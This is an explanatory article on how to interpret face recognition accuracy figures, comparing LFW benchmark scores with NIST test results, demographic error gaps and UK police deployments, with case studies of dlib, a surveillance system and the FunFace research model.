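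| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Neurotechnology's algorithm rejects about 20 times as many genuine pairs when one photograph comes from a kiosk as when it compares a visa portrait with an officer's webcam picture. The kiosk test also allows ten times as many false matches, so the gap would be wider if both tests used the same limit.

A much-quoted comparison supports a similar point, but it is less reliable. Sony and colleagues report that the best algorithms in NIST's tests had an FNMR of 0.07% on visa photographs and 3.38% on border and kiosk photographs, a 48-fold difference. The kiosk figure is close to the 3.34% in the October results. The visa figure is harder to confirm because the October list has no category for comparing visa photographs only with each other. Sony and colleagues give the visa figure's FMR as one in 10,000, while Dai and colleagues say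 NIST reports visa results at one in a million. Even if both figures are right, the kiosk result comes from a threshold ten times stricter than the visa result, which accounts for some of the difference.

The travellers in the kiosk photographs were cooperating in a partly controlled place, although Sony and colleagues also call the setting "unconstrained" and "non-cooperative". The travellers wanted the machine to recognise them, while a person walking past a street camera may not.

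With good photographs, the leading systems are more accurate than an LFW score suggests. A score of 99.8% could be read as about two errors per 1,000 pairs, whether genuine or impostor. The best algorithm for visa and border photographs wrongly rejects 1.4 travellers in 1,000 while accepting one impostor pair in a million. The WebFace42M team also entered a network in an earlier NIST test. According to Dai and colleagues, it rejected 0.34% of genuine visa pairs and 0.88% of genuine border pairs at the same false acceptance rate. Networks trained on part of WebFace42M score about 99.8% on LFW, at a far looser threshold.

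The border photographs average 38 pixels between the pupils, about the same as in LFW, so these results do not depend on very detailed pictures. It matters more that an officer pointed the camera and the traveller looked at it.

Ageing is a smaller obstacle than the cross-age tests made from LFW's people suggest. The best algorithm does as well on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart as on mugshots in general, and the median algorithm's FNMR rises only from 0.44% to 0.61%. This fits the earlier evidence that ageing alone doesn't explain the low scores on Cross-Age LFW. Megvii's trouble with ageing in 2015 isn't good evidence about the current leading algorithms.

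Products differ widely in accuracy, even among companies serious enough to enter. The median algorithm rejects 17 times as many genuine border pairs as the best. In March, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed an algorithm in 112th place on border photographs with an FNMR of 1.08%, nearly four times October's best. A company with either error rate could advertise a near-perfect LFW score.

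An algorithm's rank also depends on the type of photograph. An algorithm from the American company ROC placed fourth on mugshots in the March results and 14th on pairs with turned heads. In January, Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reported that another algorithm placed 131st on kiosk photographs and 181st on turned heads. A buyer therefore needs the results for the type of photograph the intended camera will take.

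NIST says that its tests do not certify products. They use existing photographs, so they can't measure how well a company's camera or instructions work. NIST also sets each threshold using the photographs in the test, an advantage that an airport doesn't have.

### Outside the capture envelope

Grother says that face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of poses, lighting, sharpness and other conditions that a system can tolerate. This envelope has grown. In a demonstration from about 2023, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched the gallery with later photographs of himself. Algorithms ranked the portrait first even when the later photograph showed his head turned 60 degrees. In the 2026 version, they also ranked it first for a full profile, although most still failed on some other photographs of him. The demonstration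 covers only one man's face and doesn't give an error rate, but LFW could hardly show this progress because it contains almost no profiles.

Results were similar for good photographs in a larger study. Kim and colleagues report that the best system in a NIST search test missed 0.13% of people when comparing visa and border photographs in a gallery of 12.4 million.

Grother lists very poor image quality, ageing over long periods, childhood and injury as the main remaining causes of error. Poor pictures can also produce false matches, as the tests on shrunken LFW faces showed. In one of Grother's examples, a face only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's. The FMR and FNMR both rise as the head turns away from the camera.

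NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) gives a similar warning about its own headline figures. It attributes the low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots, taken with the person's cooperation and an attendant present, and says accuracy will fall without a proper photographic setup or quality check.

### Who is falsely matched

A single FMR can hide large differences between groups of people. Grother's table shows results for one algorithm, from the company Innovatrics, at a threshold meant to give an FMR of about one in 33,000. It covers only pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country.

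| Country of birth of both men | FMR |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

At the same threshold, the algorithm is about 15 times as likely to confuse two Ghanaian men as two Polish men. It confuses a Polish man with a Ghanaian man at most about once in a million comparisons. A test that pairs people at random from all over the world includes many of these easy pairs, which lower the overall FMR.

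Grother's results for a second algorithm, covering six countries, show how sex and age affect the FMR. Among people aged 20 to 35, the FMR for two women was 1.3 to 3.3 times the rate for two men from the same country. For two people over 65 of the same sex, it was about 3 to 13 times the rate for two people aged 20 to 35. In the younger group, the algorithm was 7 to 19 times less likely to match a man with a woman than to match two men. LFW's many mixed-sex impostor pairs are therefore easy for modern software as well as for people.

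Children are another difficult group. Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones, but Grother quotes Apple's warning that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

LFW could not reveal differences like those in the table. It has about 19 impostor pairs of Asian people. At a false match rate of one in 1,600, about one in 80 tests of that size would produce a false match. NIST's 2019 study compared nearly 200 algorithms using more than 18 million images of over 8 million people.

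The demographic differences have persisted even as accuracy has generally improved. Singal (2026) reported in September that they remained in the latest results, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists how both error rates vary by age, sex and race for each algorithm, so a buyer can check a particular product. The gap in Grother's table was measured for one algorithm, and its size should not be applied to others.

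### Searching Britain's police database

British police can search about 19 million photographs of people, taken at police stations and stored in the Police National Database. An officer submits an image from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and an algorithm from the company Cognitec returns possible matches. This is called retrospective face recognition because the search takes place after the event. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the police run about 25,000 such searches a month. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at any match, and the police treat it as a lead rather than evidence.

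The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm for the government. When the person searched for was in the gallery, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting the police used. In its summary, the Home Office also said that the algorithm was more likely to return wrong people from some demographic groups in "a limited set of circumstances", but it gave no figures.

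A news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database quotes NPL's own report on false positive identification rates at a lower threshold. This rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match.

| Person sought (not in the gallery) | False positive identification rate | Wrong results in 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
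| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

The rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. Reporting results only by ethnicity would have hidden this difference, and reporting only an overall rate would have hidden all the differences in the table. These rates and the 99% success rate come from different settings, so they do not describe the system's performance at a single setting. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that NPL also found significant differences in error rates between age groups.

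A higher threshold reduces false positives for everyone, but it also produces fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully pressed to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Choosing the threshold meant deciding how many innocent people should appear in search results, and Black and Asian people were affected more. The data protection regulator, the ICO, was not told for a long time. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), since the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

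The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic differences. It has also asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter.

The success rate of over 99% applies to the photographs in NPL's test. The rate for everyday searches is hard to know, because a missed match usually looks the same as a search for somebody who isn't in the database. The police learn of the mistake only if they identify the person in some other way. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* gives 31,078 searches by London's Metropolitan Police in 2023–24 and 3,813 by Police Scotland, but these counts don't measure accuracy.

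### Live cameras in the street

In live face recognition, a camera films people as they walk past and software compares each face with a watchlist. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that their NEC algorithm performed well. They asked NPL to find out how it performed in police use.

NPL found that the live system had an 89% chance of recognising a person on the watchlist who walked past. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the chance of a false alert for anyone else was at worst one in 6,000. Because each face is compared with all 10,000 images, this is roughly one false match in 60 million comparisons, a far stricter operating point than any in NIST's one-to-one results. The system missed about one in nine people on the watchlist, while the best algorithm in NIST's test wrongly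 rejects about one traveller in 700 when it compares visa and border photographs. The stricter threshold and the moving crowd must each account for some of this difference.

If 30,000 people walked past the camera in a day and ten of them were on the watchlist, then on NPL's figures the police would get about nine correct alerts and up to five false ones, and would miss one wanted person. Police have reportedly had fewer false alerts than one per 6,000 people, which is plausible because actual watchlists can be smaller.

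Police can count false alerts, because the officer who stops someone usually finds out on the spot that the match was wrong. Wanted people the system misses go uncounted, since nobody stops them. A deployment with very few false alerts may have a very good algorithm or a strict threshold that misses many people, and police can't tell which from the number of alerts. NPL could measure misses because it knew who was in front of the camera.

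At the settings the police used, NPL found no statistically significant differences by age, sex or ethnicity in the live system, but differences in such rare errors are difficult to detect. By the rule of ten, measuring a false alert rate of one in 6,000 takes about 60,000 independent passers-by from each group. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes NPL's later test of a rival live system, which used the same method and photographs, so the two products can be compared under the same conditions.

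### People the camera fails to capture

A face recognition system can fail before it compares any faces, because it may not get a usable picture of a traveller who is too short for the camera, walks too fast or looks down at a suitcase. The US Department of Homeland Security counts these failures along with matching errors in its scenario tests, in which volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up of a real setting.

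If $c$ is the share of genuine users whom the system fails to capture, the share it fails altogether is

$$c + (1-c)\times \text{FNMR}.$$

For example, with a capture failure rate $c$ of 3% and an FNMR of 0.14%, the gate would fail about 3.1% of honest travellers, and a perfect matching algorithm would only reduce that to 3%. An LFW score does not include $c$.

Some systems reject a picture before matching if a program gives it a low quality score. This can reduce the FNMR while increasing $c$. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that poor quality scores did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. A gate with a strict quality check may therefore turn away people whom its algorithm would have recognised, and its FNMR would not include them.

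## How to read a published LFW score

On the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) home page, its makers write that they published the set to help researchers, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". They add that it is too small to test any software thoroughly, and they refer readers who want to assess products to NIST's tests. But their results page has listed scores for commercial systems from Baidu, Face++ and others, so a visitor could easily mistake it for a buyer's guide.

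The details needed to interpret a score are often near it in the paper or manual. The three claims below come from a software library, a surveillance system and a research model.

### A software library: 99.38%

dlib is a free software library with a face recognition network. The Python package face_recognition lets programmers use this network with a few simple commands, and its front page advertises an accuracy of 99.38%. The figure comes from Davis King, who wrote dlib and announced the network in the dlib blog's *High Quality Face Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2017). It means about 37 wrong answers on LFW's 6,000 pairs.

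King took more care than many developers do. The network learned from about 3 million images of 7,485 people, and King left out people who appear in LFW. King also insisted on testing every LFW image, so where dlib's detector misses a face, the tester has to supply a box like the one the detector would have drawn. This follows LFW's rules, but the score doesn't count the detector's misses, which would cause a user's program to fail.

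dlib's example program *face_recognition.py* lists the network's accuracy for three settings. The network scored 99.38% in an unusually slow mode, in which the program makes 100 slightly altered copies of each face and averages their embeddings.

| Altered copies of each face | LFW accuracy | Wrong pairs in 6,000 (approx.) | Time per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.38% | 37 | 100 times as long |
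| 10 | 99.3% | 42 | 10 times as long |
| None | 99.13% | 52 | Normal |

The face_recognition package samples each face only once by default, so a program copied from its front page should score about 99.13%, with 15 more errors than the advertised figure implies.

Both dlib and the package declare a match when two embeddings are less than 0.6 apart, so users at least know the threshold used for the score. Neither gives the false match rate (FMR) at that threshold. If half of the 52 errors at the normal setting were false matches, the FMR would be about 0.9%, or one impostor pair in 115. At that rate, a stranger at a door that opens for 100 employees would match nearly one of them on average.

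King gave a similar warning in reply to a reader of the blog. Comparing 30 images with each other takes 435 comparisons, and the chance of at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.9938^{435} \approx 93\%.$$

This estimate assumes that the comparisons are independent and that errors are equally common on matched and mismatched pairs. Neither assumption is quite true, but someone sorting a family album should still expect mistakes.

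The software's developers also warn that it works less well for some groups. King says that LFW and the training data are both biased towards white adult American public figures, and that other people would probably need a different threshold. The package's front page warns that it easily mixes up children at the default setting. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Problems*, Geitgey, who wrote the package, calls its lower accuracy on Asian faces "a real problem" and blames training sets made from pictures of celebrities. Geitgey suggests a stricter threshold, such as 0.5, for users who get false matches. None of these warnings includes an error rate, and a user who changes the threshold no longer has a published accuracy to rely on.

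The published LFW score for dlib is good evidence that the software can sort clear photographs of adults when mistakes do little harm, but it gives no reason to trust dlib to control a lock.

### A surveillance system: no false acceptances among 4,069 strangers

Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, describe a system that checks video for known faces, number plates, weapons, fires and violence. They tested its face module on LFW, but with an open-set search instead of the usual 6,000 pairs. They enrolled the 96 people who have at least 15 photographs each and searched for them with 1,577 other photographs. The module identified the right person in 97.0% of these searches. They also searched with the photographs of the 4,069 people who appear in LFW only once, and the module matched none of them to an enrolled person.

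This test is in some ways more useful than the standard one because it includes people who are not in the gallery, uses the finished system's threshold, and reports the two kinds of error separately. The module never confused one enrolled person with another, so the roughly 47 failures were all enrolled people whom it labelled "Unknown".

The paper reports the false acceptance rate as 0%. By the rule of three, no errors in 4,069 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to

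$$1 - 0.05^{1/4069} \approx 0.074\%,$$

or one stranger in about 1,360. (The paper's smaller test, with 20 strangers, also gave 0%, which is compatible with a true rate of 14%.) Since the module compares each stranger with 96 people, the limit for a single comparison is about one in 130,000, if the comparisons are independent. That is much stricter than anything the standard LFW test could establish. But a company that enrolled 1,000 people would make about ten times as many comparisons per stranger, and the limit would rise to about one stranger in 130.

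The number of strangers may also be slightly too high. The table lists 4,069, which is everyone in LFW with a single photograph. But Dumitru and Spînu excluded every picture in which the detector did not find exactly one face, and LFW's loose crops often include other people. If the exclusions removed any of the 4,069, the module was tested on fewer strangers than the table lists.

The test gives little help in choosing a threshold. Dumitru and Spînu tried several on the same photographs and found no false acceptances at any of them, while the share of enrolled people recognised rose from 83.0% at the strictest to 98.8% at the loosest. LFW's strangers were too few or too easy to show where false acceptances begin. The paper credits a "double threshold", which requires an embedding distance below 1.0 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.4. By the paper's own formula, a distance of 1.0 is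 a similarity of

$$1 - \frac{1.0^2}{2} = 0.5,$$

so any face that passes the first condition also passes the second. In effect there is only one threshold.

The score also depends on who is in the test. The network was trained on Glint360K, which very probably includes many of LFW's celebrities, and the 96 enrolled people are among the most photographed in LFW. Employees at a military site or an office are much less likely to be in the training data.

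Above all, LFW consists of press photographs, but the system is meant for video. The only face test on video used a clip of one known and one unknown person. The system handled both correctly, but two people are far too few to estimate an error rate. According to the paper, performance declines with night lighting and with very small or partly covered faces.

Dumitru and Spînu nevertheless call results on still images a "conservative estimate" of performance on video. Their evidence comes from fires and number plates, where the system combines several frames before it decides. Requiring a fire to persist over several frames cut false alarms from 52% of harmless clips to 4%. The paper describes no such step for faces, which the module accepts or rejects one frame at a time, so more frames give a stranger more chances to be accepted. Suppose 1,000 strangers a day each spend three seconds in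 view, and the system checks ten frames a second. At the upper limit of 0.074%, it would make 0.7 false acceptances a day if all the frames of a person gave the same answer, and 22 if every frame were independent. If video frames were as good as press photographs, the true figure would lie between these two.

### A research model: 99.85%

Babnik and colleagues report that their best FunFace network scores 99.85% on LFW, which is nine errors. If the network classified the seven mislabelled pairs correctly, seven of those errors come from the wrong labels and only two are real mistakes.

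The rest of the table lists 18 combinations of training method and training set, all scoring between 99.80% and 99.85%, a range of three pairs. AdaFace alone spanned that range in another of the paper's experiments, scoring 99.80% when trained on unaltered pictures and 99.85% when the researchers also rotated, masked and otherwise altered them. A reader therefore can't use LFW to decide whether FunFace is a better method than AdaFace.

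The paper does not mention removing LFW's people from the training data, but that hardly affects this score. FunFace scored 99.82% and 99.83% with two training sets derived from MS-Celeb-1M, which contain many of LFW's celebrities. It scored highest with WebFace4M, in which an audit found none of those celebrities. The background can't have helped much either, because the images are tightly cropped.

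Babnik and colleagues give the LFW result little weight, rating the test's difficulty as "Low" and saying that FunFace performs about as well as its rivals on good images. Other results in the paper are more useful for choosing a system. On IJB-C, the same network rejects 2.7% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in 10,000 and 4.4% at one in 100,000. On the surveillance faces of SurvFace, it rejects 29% of genuine pairs even with a threshold so loose that it accepts 30% of impostor pairs.

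The score is good evidence that the network and its image preprocessing work properly, and that FunFace is among the leading methods on easy photographs.

### Six questions to ask

The same few questions settle most of what a reader can learn from a claim like these.

1. Which protocol and crop did the developers use? "Tested on LFW" may refer to accuracy on the 6,000 pairs, a search like Dumitru and Spînu's, or something else, and scores from different tests aren't comparable. It also matters whether the developers dropped pictures in which their detector failed.
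2. Which training data did they use, and did they remove LFW's people? The answer matters most for results at a strict FMR and for vision-language models.
3. How many errors did the system make? For the standard test, subtract the percentage from 100 and multiply by 60. Sighthound (2015), a company that sells computer vision systems, announced that its 99.79% ranked first, "beating Google, Baidu and Facebook". Baidu had 99.77%, so the lead over Baidu was about one pair.
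4. Which threshold did they use, and what did they set it on? A product can't fit its threshold to the test pairs, as the standard procedure does. It ships with one chosen in advance, and its manual should state the FMR that the threshold is meant to allow.
5. What images, people and gallery size will the system meet in use? A phone compares its owner's face with one stored face, at arm's length. A camera over a shop door may compare hundreds of small, moving faces with thousands of stored ones.
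6. Is there a result at a stated FMR on images like those? Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, for judging security systems in this way, and NIST publishes such results for several kinds of photograph.

The answer to the last question will be no for some uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 in NIST's tests under cooperative conditions, but describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure. A buyer who wants to monitor a street would have to test the system there, with volunteers whose identities are known.

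### What LFW is still good for

The official LFW labels have stayed the same, so researchers can compare a score from 2009 with one from 2026. The test can still detect large differences. The gap between dlib's 37 errors and FunFace's nine is too large to be chance, although neither number predicts performance at a border gate.

LFW is also commonly used to compare models that learn from limited data. The researchers who built CASIA-WebFace, a public training set of 494,414 images, encouraged others to train on it and report their LFW scores. When everyone uses the same training images, a higher score is more likely to come from a better method. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that researchers who train on computer-generated faces, to avoid collecting photographs of real people, still test on real ones. Where such models score well below 99.8%, LFW can still show which is better.

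In one comparison, 24 models were ranked on each test by how many genuine pairs they rejected at a threshold that allowed no false matches. LFW's ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with those from the other tests of real faces, and none of the others did better. These rankings are unstable, however, because a single impostor pair determines the threshold. Generated faces may also replace LFW for ranking models, since two collections of them, MorphFace and Vec2Face, produced rankings much like those from the real tests.

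The most practical use of a published LFW score is to check that a system works at all. A programmer who installs a public model can run it on the 6,000 pairs and compare the result with the published score. Since the model and the pairs are the same, luck in the choice of pairs can't explain a difference. The pictures are a 173-megabyte download, and processing all 13,233 would take about 18 minutes at the 83 milliseconds per picture that Dumitru and Spînu measured for their face module on a laptop.

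One reader of the dlib blog tried to reproduce the published LFW figures and scored 0.11 percentage points lower, a difference of about seven pairs. The reader had replaced dlib's face detector with a newer one. Davis King, who wrote dlib, advised going back to the original detector because the network was trained on faces cropped that way. Other readers described mistakes that rerunning the benchmark should reveal, such as leaving the faces unaligned or comparing embeddings by cosine similarity when the network was trained for Euclidean distance.

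*Labeled Faces in the Wild for Face Recognition* (2020) describes testing dlib's network on the 1,000 test pairs that LFW provides for development. The network was run through DeepFace, an open-source package that shares its name with Facebook's system. It got 73 pairs wrong, compared with the six to nine expected from its published accuracy. It accepted 28 of the 500 impostor pairs (5.6%) and rejected 45 of the 500 genuine pairs (9%).

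The likelier cause is the preparation of the pictures, such as the crop, the alignment or the detector, because a badly chosen threshold can't explain all of the errors. Moving the threshold raises one error rate and lowers the other, but both were several times higher than they should have been. Even if all 52 errors in dlib's ordinary mode had been of one kind, that rate would have been only 1.7%. The programmer would want to find the fault before using the system on anything harder.

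A low LFW score is more informative than a high one because the benchmark is easy. In an invented example, a buyer is considering 100 systems, of which 20 are good enough for a border gate. All 20 score above 99.7% on LFW, and so do 60 of the other 80. The buyer can rule out any system that scores below 99.7%, but one that scores above it has only a 25% chance of being good enough, up from 20% before the test.

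The exception is a system built for a different kind of picture, such as the network that Knoche and colleagues trained for small faces. A buyer who used LFW to shortlist systems for a distant camera might have rejected that network in favour of ArcFace, which does worse on poor images.
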